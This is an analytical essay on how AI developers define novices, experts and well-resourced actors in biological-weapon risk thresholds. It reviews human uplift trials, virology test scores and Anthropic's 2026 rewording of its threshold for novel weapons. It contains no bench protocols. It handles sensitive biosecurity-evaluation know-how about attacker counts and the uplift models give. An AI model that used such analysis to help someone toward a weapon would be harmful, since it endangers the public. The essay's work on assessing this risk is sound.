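Righetti defines his groups more carefully than most companies do. His first column requires a doctorate in laboratory biology, which excludes the modeller, who most likely belongs with the STEM graduates. The technician is harder to place because, without a degree, they fall under "others", where the average chance of being able to make the virus is 0.1%. That seems too low for someone with ten years in a laboratory.

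Even if the average is right, the mix of people inside the category can matter. The average implies that 200,000 of the 200 million are capable, which would be true if the group included a million experienced technicians, 20% of them were capable, and no one else was. But Righetti's estimate that AI increases this group's ability tenfold would then look doubtful, because it treats the group as if most of them were beginners. If the capable ones are nearly all technicians, who gain about as much from AI as the biologists do, their number might only double, to 400,000 instead of 2 million. The group's attempts in the AI scenario would fall from 0.040 a year to 0.008.

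### How many well-resourced actors are there?

For novel weapons, there are fewer actors and the possible harm is greater, so the number of actors has more influence on the result. In February 2026, Anthropic described three steps that would all have to happen: a well-resourced group would try to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, succeed in making it, and then use it or release it by accident. It called each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely, but gave no numbers. It also varied its description of the actor, from "moderately resourced" to "already well-resourced", with "expert-backed teams" as an example.

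The August edition did include numbers, according to thezvi. Anthropic reportedly gave each actor a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of being used per decade. The commentary also reports overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

At the low end, one actor's chance of completing all three steps is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000. At the high end it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. Getting the overall estimates requires multiplying these chances by a number of actors.

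| Number of actors | Low end, per decade | High end, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 5 |

Ten actors would produce both of the reported totals exactly. This number is only an inference, because the commentary gives no number of actors and attributes the lower total to other estimates that Anthropic cited. Still, the same round number is unlikely to fit both totals by chance. With a hundred actors, the high estimate would be about 1 in 5 per decade, or 18% after allowing for decades in which more than one succeeds.

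Whether ten is a sensible number depends on what "well-resourced" means. Thousands of companies and university departments have the money and the recent PhDs that Anthropic's current policy describes, and Aum Shinrikyo came close to having both. Ten seems more like a count of governments. It would suit Anthropic's 2025 policy better, because that policy's higher threshold referred to "moderately resourced state programs".

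The intelligence evidence also concerns governments rather than private groups. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. "Several" could mean ten, but the word doesn't confirm that number.

Perhaps Anthropic counted only teams that might realistically want such a weapon, which would fit its policy's focus on realistic attackers. Ten teams is then believable, but the chance of an attempt should probably be higher than 1–10%, because the count already leaves out teams with no motive. A 1–10% chance makes sense if the count includes every team with the means, but there are far more than ten of those. An assessor could defend either approach, but would underestimate the risk by combining the count of ten with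 the low chance of an attempt.

The commentary makes a similar complaint on different grounds. It points out that Anthropic itself thinks the first step is probably happening already, and it considers 1–10% low for a large state that believed it could succeed. If three of the ten actors were certain to try, the total would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 14 at the high end, and from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 650 at the low end. However, a state with an offensive programme isn't necessarily trying to make something worse than COVID-19, so even three may be too many. The commentary also argues that Anthropic's range for use is too low, especially for accidental release.

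A hundred actors would be less than ten times as dangerous as ten, because the extra ninety would be less capable and so less likely to succeed. If each of the extra ninety had a tenth of the original chance, the high estimate would be about 1 in 26, compared with 1 in 50 for the original ten. But Anthropic's threshold concerns models that could replace scarce experts, and such a model would help the extra ninety most. It would make each actor more likely to succeed and increase the number of actors worth counting. An assessor who fixes the count at ten and changes only the chance of success would miss the increase in the number of actors.

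### What to fill in when the definition leaves it out

A risk estimate needs a value for each of the following, so an assessor who doesn't choose one openly will still be assuming one.

- **Number:** how many people or groups fit the description, and whether that includes people with no wish to attack.
- **Starting skill:** what they can already do at the bench, as well as what they have studied.
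- **Money and equipment:** roughly how much they can spend, and whether they can use a laboratory.
- **Time and persistence:** how long they have, and how many failures they will put up with.
- **Use of the model:** one conversation, or regular help for months.
- **Baseline:** which year's tools they would have otherwise, and whether those include other AI models.
- **Willingness:** how likely each of them is to try in a given year, without repeating an allowance already made in the count.

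## Who was counted as a novice or an expert in the tests?

Researchers running a human trial have to set the participants' skill, time and equipment, which a threshold can leave unstated. The main trials with AI models from 2025 used very different people to stand in for low-skilled attackers. Participants in one were laboratory beginners, mostly students, and in another they were arts graduates and programmers. In a third, Anthropic used contractors and did not state their backgrounds.

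### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest trial ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how 153 beginners performed on five exercises that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The exercises used harmless materials and ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells.

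Participants had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. This rule ignored education, so it would probably have admitted the modeller, despite the doctorate, and it would have turned away the technician. Most participants were undergraduates (81%). Half came from biological fields, 32% from other STEM fields, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. The sample is close to Anthropic's example of someone with an undergraduate STEM degree, except that many participants had presumably not finished their degrees and almost a fifth were studying something else. Only about half clearly had the "relevant" background in OpenAI's definition.

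The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone and could repeat an exercise as often as they liked. Staff taught them safety but gave no technical help. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

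The main measure was how many people completed the three central exercises. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have seriously hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

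Other measures suggest the models helped a little. In the cell-growing exercise, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they designed after the trial, the researchers combined all the exercises and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

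Righetti, one of this trial's senior authors, had imagined in his risk model a trial in which AI enabled another 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus. A standard calculation from the counts in this trial puts the real change in the success rate with AI between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of his scenario. But 6.6% of the people without AI succeeded, while he assumed that only 1% of graduates could make a virus without it. This is most likely because the exercises were easier than making a virus, since participants had a working laboratory and never had to join the stages together.

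Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. This fits the earlier argument that a video can show a movement that text only describes. Participants rated each model separately, so the ratings don't show that YouTube was more useful than all the models combined, and those with models used them more often than any one website. Between the second week and the eighth, however, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

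The trial also gives a rough measure of how many questions beginners ask. Participants with models each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over 37 sessions. Anthropic's threat model was based on dozens of queries over weeks or months. Heavy users did no better than light users in the cell-growing exercise, so the extra prompts may have reflected difficulty as much as they provided help.

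### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in a trial with no laboratory. They defined novices as people with "little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments" and relied on participants to report their own backgrounds.

The 57 participants were in two groups. Ten, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written questions about biology. Their degrees were in subjects such as English, film, communications and psychology, although two had studied computing and one was taking a psychology master's with a concentration in neuroscience. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds, could program in Python, and did longer tasks that required coding. The film graduate has less technical education than anyone in Anthropic's lower tier, but an engineer who can program fits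 that tier well.

Most of the people who answered the written questions were paid staff, and some participants in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. They were beginners in biology but unusually practised with AI. The trial may therefore reflect poorly what an ordinary novice would have achieved in 2025, and perhaps better what novices can achieve now that more people use these models every day.

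Participants had up to 90 minutes for most kinds of question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. The ten people from the written group alternated between working with and without models, so each served as their own comparison. By the study's allocation, they produced about 390 answers, or nearly 40 each. Even with that many answers, the sample was only ten people, and a different ten might have gained noticeably more or less from using the models.

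Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is only about 3.4 times as high. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, because the study labels the interval that way. Accuracies of 5% and 17% give an odds ratio of about 3.9 (17/83 divided by 5/95), and rounding could explain the remaining difference. The figure to use for the increase in right answers is 3.4.

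Models made no clear difference on only one task, for which everyone received the scientific paper that described the method they needed. The average score was 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them, though an accidental omission from the instructions makes this result less reliable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, because participants had the paper, they had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right information, and it would shrink for an actor who already had the right document.

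Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with models scored 0.25. Even people who worked with AI for a living failed to use much of what the models could do.

### Why the laboratory and computer trials can both be right

The two trials measured different skills. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find or work out an answer, while Hong and colleagues also measured whether they could carry out the steps by hand, in the right order, over several weeks.

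A large gain in knowledge can barely change the final result if something else causes most of the failures. Suppose that 80% of people without a model and 95% of people with one work out what to do within eight weeks, and that 7% of those people in each group then manage to do it. The success rates would be 5.6% and 6.7%, or about four and five people in groups the size of those in the laboratory trial. A quiz in the first week could still have shown a very large gap between the two groups.

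Time also matters, because the longer people have, the more they can make up for not having a model by using the internet. Someone with 90 minutes and a search engine may not find the answer to a hard question, whereas someone with 156 hours in a laboratory can watch videos, try something, fail and look again.

The laboratory results don't fit very well with the idea that models supply theory and leave beginners to struggle with the manual work. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, though more than half of the people without models also managed it. Participants had far more trouble assembling DNA, partly because the exercise required design work on a computer. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for this exercise, and beginners couldn't tell that the advice was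 wrong. In the computer trial, by contrast, the largest gain was on a coding task, where programmers scored 0.78 with models and 0.17 without.

Those programmers may have been better at getting useful work out of a model. If so, an actor's ability also depends on skill with AI, which none of the six companies' tiers mentions.

### Anthropic's two-day planning trial

Anthropic's trial tested only planning. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model's knowledge was useful to real people, which a quiz cannot measure. It compared the model with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to reach. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. The comparison evidently left out older work, since Hong and colleagues cite a text-based human study that OpenAI published in January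 2024.

Anthropic described the trial in the system card for Claude 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Nobody told the participants which tools to use or how. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

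The participants were contractors from SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that find people for AI projects. Anthropic does not state their education, laboratory experience or age. They may have had basic STEM backgrounds, since Anthropic used the trial to decide whether its models had reached the threshold for people with such backgrounds, but the two companies also supply highly qualified specialists. Their fields would also matter, because biology graduates would probably begin with higher scores than mathematicians.

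The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that figure to rule out the need for its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. By February 2026, Anthropic was listing 2.8 times as the threshold for those safeguards.

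The comparison group scored 25%, so the upper mark of five times that score was 125%, which no plan could reach unless the marking scheme allowed more than full marks. Anthropic's alternative mark was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%.

The model may have reached the lower mark, but the trial was too small to tell. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points around both averages. If the true figures were 38% without the model and 50% with it, the ratio would be 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. Such extremes are unlikely, but far smaller errors would put the ratio above 2.8. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic's decision to add safeguards anyway was sensible. Anthropic also acknowledged that written plans predict real-world results much less well than a trial that includes tacit knowledge, access to materials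 and persistence.

### Would the three test cases have counted as novices?

The Claude 4 system card gives another definition of a novice, from a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic collected answers from three groups of people, defined by their education and not by hands-on experience. Novices had STEM degrees, intermediates had degrees in the relevant subject, and experts had doctorates in it.

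The table shows where the three test cases would probably fall. It represents the five-person funded team by one member because these studies mostly assessed people individually.

| Study | Who counted as a novice | The modeller | The technician | A member of the funded team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Up to two weeks of hands-on experience | Novice | Excluded | Novice |
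| Zhang and colleagues, computer | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments | Novice, on a literal reading | Excluded | Novice |
| Anthropic, 33 questions | A STEM degree | Expert, if computational biology is relevant | In none of the groups | Novice or intermediate |
| Anthropic, two-day plan | Not stated | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The modeller could therefore have been a novice in the laboratory trial and an expert in Anthropic's question set. The technician doesn't fit in either, because researchers exclude people with laboratory experience in order to study beginners, and a classification by degree leaves out anyone without one. These studies therefore left out the person who, in Ouagrham-Gormley's view, might gain most from a model. In the laboratory trial's cell-growing exercise, participants with more biology experience did not gain clearly more or less from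 models, but the entry rule had already excluded everyone with much laboratory practice.

In the 33-question test, the model stood in for an "uplifted novice", and Anthropic would have considered the threshold reached if the model matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat them on 17. This method assumes that a novice can make full use of a model's knowledge. The computer trial suggests that people often get much less from a model, so the method is cautious, but the novice it measures is still hypothetical.

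### Newer models and better-qualified participants

The models in all these trials are now several generations old. Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the newest of its most capable models with systems that did not exist when the trials took place. The 2025 trials are still useful for showing how researchers chose and tested people, but their results are out of date as estimates of what a novice could do with the best AI available.

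Anthropic did not repeat the two-day trial for every new model. Its February 2026 Risk Report gave the result for Opus 4 instead of one for the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained that it saves expensive human trials for models below the frontier, where it needs to find out which level of safeguards is necessary. Its most capable models already had the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic ran new trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, recruiting biologists with doctorates or equivalent training and no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus by a published method. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. Nobody produced a complete plan, but the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Opus 4.6. The six who had only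 the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

Anthropic lists this trial under known biological weapons, where its threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but the participants were biologists with doctorates, well above that level. Their errors offer some reassurance about novices, who would presumably make at least as many. But the trial can't show how much the model would improve a novice's plan, because a novice would start from a lower level and might gain more, or might be unable to use the advice at all.

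An earlier group of ten people averaged 5.6 serious errors with Opus 4.5, fewer than the later group made with the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group contained different people and could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Either difference may have outweighed the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

The meaning of "expert" also changes within the system card. A table describes the planning trial as a test of whether models help "human experts", meaning the biologists, but another row can treat a biologist with a doctorate as someone who needs an expert's help. Elsewhere, Anthropic contrasts such biologists with experts in virology or weapons defence. In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic attack, and graders judged none of the plans both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, but the specialists consistently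 produced largely feasible scenarios.

### What does an expert score of 22.1% mean?

Many assessments skip human trials and compare a model's score with an existing expert score. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Specialists averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic considers it notable when a model reaches this score.

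The experts were virologists, who were given questions from their own areas of research. According to Zhang et al., they saw each question for the first time and had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues. So "expert" here means a specialist in the subject, working alone and fairly quickly on an unfamiliar problem.

The scoring is strict, so a specialist can score 22.1% and still judge most statements correctly. Each question has several statements, and a person gets credit only for identifying every true one and no false ones. Suppose every question has five statements and a virologist judges each of them correctly 74% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. The table applies the same simplified calculation to other scores. The first four rows use the 60 questions in the computer trial, and the last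 uses Anthropic's test of its model, so the comparison is approximate.

| Who answered | Questions entirely correct | Matching accuracy on each of five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing | 3% | 50% |
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 55% |
| Virologists with the internet | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 28% | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% | 90% |

On this calculation, novices without AI did barely better than chance, and novices with AI did about as well as the virologists. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four tests for which they had expert scores. This is impressive because the novices included a film graduate, but they had up to 90 minutes for each question, at least three times as long as the experts. The experts might have closed some of the gap with the same amount of time.

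The score is also weak evidence of practical ability, though it could be good evidence that someone can diagnose a problem from a description or a photograph. A virologist who scores 22% may still complete difficult experiments every month, with colleagues to ask and time to repeat whatever goes wrong. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their laboratory trial partly because the models did well on this test, but beginners who used them completed the central exercises no more often than beginners who didn't.

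The virologists' score of 22.1% on VCT no longer separates one frontier model from another. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems had quickly approached perfect scores on most published tests of this kind, and treated VCT as an exception at the time. Every model Anthropic tested for the Claude 4 system card had already beaten the virologists. In September 2026, Anthropic still used 22.1% as its mark for notable ability, although Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice that.

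Another of Anthropic's comparisons used 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology, a group the modeller could easily have belonged to. They spent two or three hours designing genetic sequences on a computer, and Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as the best of them. These people are experts at design, and the task included no laboratory work, so the technician would probably do badly at it.

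### How many experts judged Claude Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic came to depend more on specialists' opinions over time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those two models, argues that the tests for novel weapons have drifted towards "vibe checks" because models keep reaching the top scores on the formal ones.

The specialists try to develop a dangerous scenario with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. A score of 1 corresponds to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 to a world-leading expert whose insights few others could provide. This scale is more specific than most actor tiers but, like California's law, describes only the model's help.

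Anthropic used more than a dozen specialists for Mythos Preview. Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision estimated that the expert panels may have had fewer than ten people in total, including only three for chemistry. They agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but wanted more experts and an independent check of the evidence.

Anthropic reports that two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert (a score of 3), while the third gave it 0, which is about as much as the scale allows them to disagree. The median was 3, but it would have been 0 if one of the first two had been replaced by someone who agreed with the third. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time.

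Nobody has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4, so the conclusion about novel weapons doesn't depend only on the chemists' disagreement. It also depends on a few people recognising a world-leading insight, which may be hard for anyone who isn't a world-leading expert. Anthropic had already called the decision for the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

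Anthropic also tried to measure whether AI can replace a specialist. It paired each of five PhD biologists with someone skilled at using language models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are far too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a general biologist with good AI support can come close to a specialist in planning, at least when a teammate knows how to get the most from the AI.

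For the first time, Anthropic also asked some of its own STEM Fellows to attempt a dangerous design, in what it called "non-expert" testing. Their plans had large gaps. The fellows said they had needed their subject-matter expertise to ask the model useful questions, so they were not typical non-experts. A novice as OpenAI or Anthropic defines the term might not have known what to ask.

### Volunteers and attackers

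Even a well-chosen novice in a trial differs from an attacker in motivation. Participants in the laboratory trial earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They worked four hours a day and were not allowed to study the subject at home. An attacker could study all evening and continue beyond the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues accept that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and suggest that future studies last longer and give people more training with AI.

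The people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were mostly paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers see this as an advantage because it gave participants little reason to cheat by using a model when they weren't supposed to. This pay arrangement also gave them little reason to keep working on a hard question. Participants knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried, and Zhang and colleagues note that no placebo for a language model exists.

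The supervised laboratory probably raised success rates. Someone else had bought and maintained the equipment and stocked the inventory, and participants could send some samples away for testing and get results within a day. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the exercises, and did not require participants to combine them into one project. They warn against concluding from their results that participants could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone.

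The trial gives a little evidence about persistence. Hong and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions as a failure, which is the right way to estimate how a random group of beginners would do. But the attackers who matter to a threat model are the ones who don't drop out. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. Both figures are higher than in the full sample, and the difference between them is statistically significant.

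## How far can a change of wording move a threshold?

Suppose a new AI model would significantly help the modeller, the technician and the funded team to make a known biological weapon, and would help nobody else. Whether the model would need stronger safeguards depends on which company developed it. The table applies four companies' current wordings and assumes that the harm would be severe enough for all four.

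| Company | The modeller | The technician | The funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably counts, unless a doctorate is more than a "basic" background | Probably counts, because a degree is only an example | Counts |
| OpenAI | Counts if "basic" is only a minimum | Counts if "basic" is only a minimum | Counts if the five degrees are in a relevant science |
| Microsoft | Doesn't count, because help to an expert with a known threat is only Medium | Counts, as either High or Critical | Counts, as High |
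| Google DeepMind | Counts, because the modeller has little money | Counts, because the technician has little money | Unclear, because "medium" has no figure |

Six of the twelve answers are clear, and none of those six is OpenAI's. The only outright contradiction is over the modeller, whom Microsoft excludes and Google DeepMind includes.

A vague label doesn't always matter. Microsoft's assessors could disagree about whether the technician is low-skilled or medium-skilled, but the model would need stronger safeguards either way.

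The vagueness could matter a great deal for OpenAI's thresholds. If "basic" is a maximum as well as a minimum, the modeller and perhaps the technician have too much background for the High threshold. Critical covers experts only for novel threats, so even a large amount of help to these people with a known weapon would count towards neither threshold.

The effect of wording is better tested within one company than across companies, because each company's staff may know what its own words mean. In 2026, Anthropic changed its wording while the same staff assessed similar models.

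### What Anthropic changed in May 2026

Anthropic worded its threshold for novel weapons three ways within fourteen months. In March 2025, the threshold covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the state programs with expert-backed teams. Version 3.3, effective May 26, changed nearly every part of the sentence, and version 3.4 kept the new wording in July.

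| Part | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Harder to cross |
| People | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Fewer actors, but richer ones |
| Task | "create/obtain and deploy" | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | Harder to cross |
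| Baseline | Not stated | What would take one of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists, in a world with the AI models of 2023 | More definite |
| Harm | "far beyond" COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Easier to cross |

The change in the kind of help is probably the most important. Suppose a well-resourced team has a 2% chance of completing a novel weapon without a leading specialist and a 20% chance with one, and an AI model raises these chances to 10% and 40%. Under version 3.0, it would be hard to deny that this is significant help, since one team's chance has grown fivefold and the other's has doubled. Under version 3.3, the model hasn't replaced the specialist, because it adds only 8 of the 18 percentage points that a specialist would add. The other team already has a specialist, so its gain doesn't count.

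If ten teams without a specialist and two teams with one all tried, the expected number of successes would triple, from 0.6 to 1.8, without the model crossing the new threshold.

The change in who counts as a threat actor is less obvious. Version 3.0 gave the expert-backed team only as an example, so the modeller, the technician and the funded team could all have counted. In version 3.3, the well-resourced team comes after the words "That is", which makes it part of the definition. This excludes the modeller and the technician, and probably the funded team too. The change has a limited effect, because a model good enough to let the modeller build such a weapon alone would almost certainly let a well-resourced team do it.

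The new wording also omits "obtain", so helping a team acquire a weapon that someone else designed no longer counts. The work must be end-to-end, so a model that could replace the specialist in designing a weapon but not in the later stages would stay below the threshold.

The change in the required harm works in the opposite direction. A weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would have done too little harm to meet version 3.0's requirement, but it would meet version 3.3's.

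### Is the new threshold harder to cross?

The new wording sets a lower level of harm, so a model could be over the new threshold without having been over the old one. The blogger thezvi doesn't take this into account in *Claude Opus 4.8*, which calls the new wording "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and another weakening of the policy.

| What the model can do | Weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Weapon far more harmful than COVID-19 |
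|---|---|---|
| Help significantly, without replacing a specialist | Crosses neither | Crosses only the old threshold |
| Replace a specialist | Crosses only the new threshold | Crosses both |

In practice, thezvi is probably still right that the new threshold is harder to reach. An AI model is likely to meet the old condition, giving scientists significant help, well before it meets the new one, replacing one of a few hundred people in the world. The new threshold's lower level of harm offsets this only if a model can replace a specialist for weapons on the scale of COVID-19 but give no significant help with anything much worse. That combination seems unlikely, and an assessor would struggle to tell the two scales of harm apart for a weapon that nobody has made.

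Such a period may have begun almost at once. On June 9, two weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. The same paragraph says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old wording. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August Risk Report similarly said that its models in general may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

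Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold depends on whether its help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic doesn't specify this in its summary. If its help did extend that far, the new wording changed whether the model crossed the threshold.

Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic released two days after the rewrite, is less likely to have crossed the old threshold, and thezvi's understanding is that it didn't cross it either. Anthropic thought the model would give limited help to people who could not already develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who had the expertise. That doubt would have been central under version 3.0, whose example was an expert-backed team, but it hardly matters under version 3.3, because people who already have the scarce expertise don't need a substitute for it.

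### Clarification or revision?

In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic wrote that it "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Opus 4.8, it called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold", and added that its past arguments for why a model hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. thezvi agrees that the change is a revision but not that it is a clarification.

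Anthropic's assurance is only that models already judged to be below the old threshold are also below the new one. A critic of a weakened policy would want to know whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one, and the assurance doesn't cover that.

Even the narrower assurance depends on which arguments Anthropic had used. It had cleared Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model that spring, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Those weaknesses are just as relevant under the new wording. If Anthropic had instead argued that the model couldn't help with anything far worse than COVID-19, that argument would now fail, because COVID-19 itself is bad enough to count.

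They are also the best evidence for Anthropic's account of what it had always meant. Before the rewrite, Anthropic was already asking whether a model had the judgement of a leading scientist, and not just whether its help was significant. But if the worry was always that experts are scarce, a team that already has experts was an odd example to choose in version 3.0. "Expert-backed" may only ever have meant recent PhDs like those in the new footnote, but a reader in February could not have known that.

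thezvi doubts that a shortage of world-leading specialists is the only barrier that matters. He thinks many barriers add up to a layered defence, and that a well-funded state might have a chance with only second-tier virologists. If so, a model could be dangerous without replacing anyone, by modestly improving the odds at each barrier. Suppose a project has to get past five independent barriers and has a 30% chance at each. Its overall chance is about 0.2%. If a model raises each chance to 45%, the overall chance rises to about 1.8%, more than seven times as high.

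By August, in a commentary on the Risk Report, thezvi had come to see replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but still worried about considering only that scenario.

A good argument for the new wording, though, is that the old one was becoming useless. Anthropic already thought that Opus 4.8 might save even experts substantial time on tasks relevant to known weapons. If "significantly help" includes saving an expert's time, every capable model will soon cross the threshold, and crossing it won't identify the most dangerous ones. Few other thresholds are as specific as the new wording, which gives assessors a person to compare the model with, a rough number of such people, a baseline year and a sum of money.

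The comparison is still hard to make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes only "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic gave outside groups a nearly final version of the model to check for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside check for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the threshold either.

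Another critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that Anthropic did no new human testing of Opus 4.8 even though it had just rewritten the threshold. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which had been through such testing. The critique points out that Opus 4.8 did better on two of the automated biology tests. One of these leads was tiny, 0.786 against 0.768, and Mythos Preview was ahead on most of the other measures, so Anthropic's comparison of the two models is fairly sound. The weaker part of its case is that it relied on tests it had designed and judged under the old wording.

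The new wording has probably affected safeguards less than verdicts on whether models cross the threshold. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and tell policymakers about the routes to a weapon that most worry it. Anthropic has made much of that extension anyway. It released Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners and gave Fable 5, the version for general use, additional biology and chemistry filters. It kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1.

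thezvi has come to expect this. He takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. If a model technically crosses but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending, because a company in a hurry will find reasons to think that its own case shouldn't count.

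The timing of the rewrite makes this worry hard to dismiss. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two weeks later and found the verdict much less clear than for earlier models. It doesn't connect the new wording with Mythos 5, but it had presumably begun testing the model by late May. The new wording is more precise and may well be better, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed it for that reason or because the change was convenient.

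### OpenAI's missing beginners

OpenAI has changed its wording too, with less argument. In April 2025 it replaced basic training, such as one introductory biology course, with a "basic relevant technical background" in its High level.

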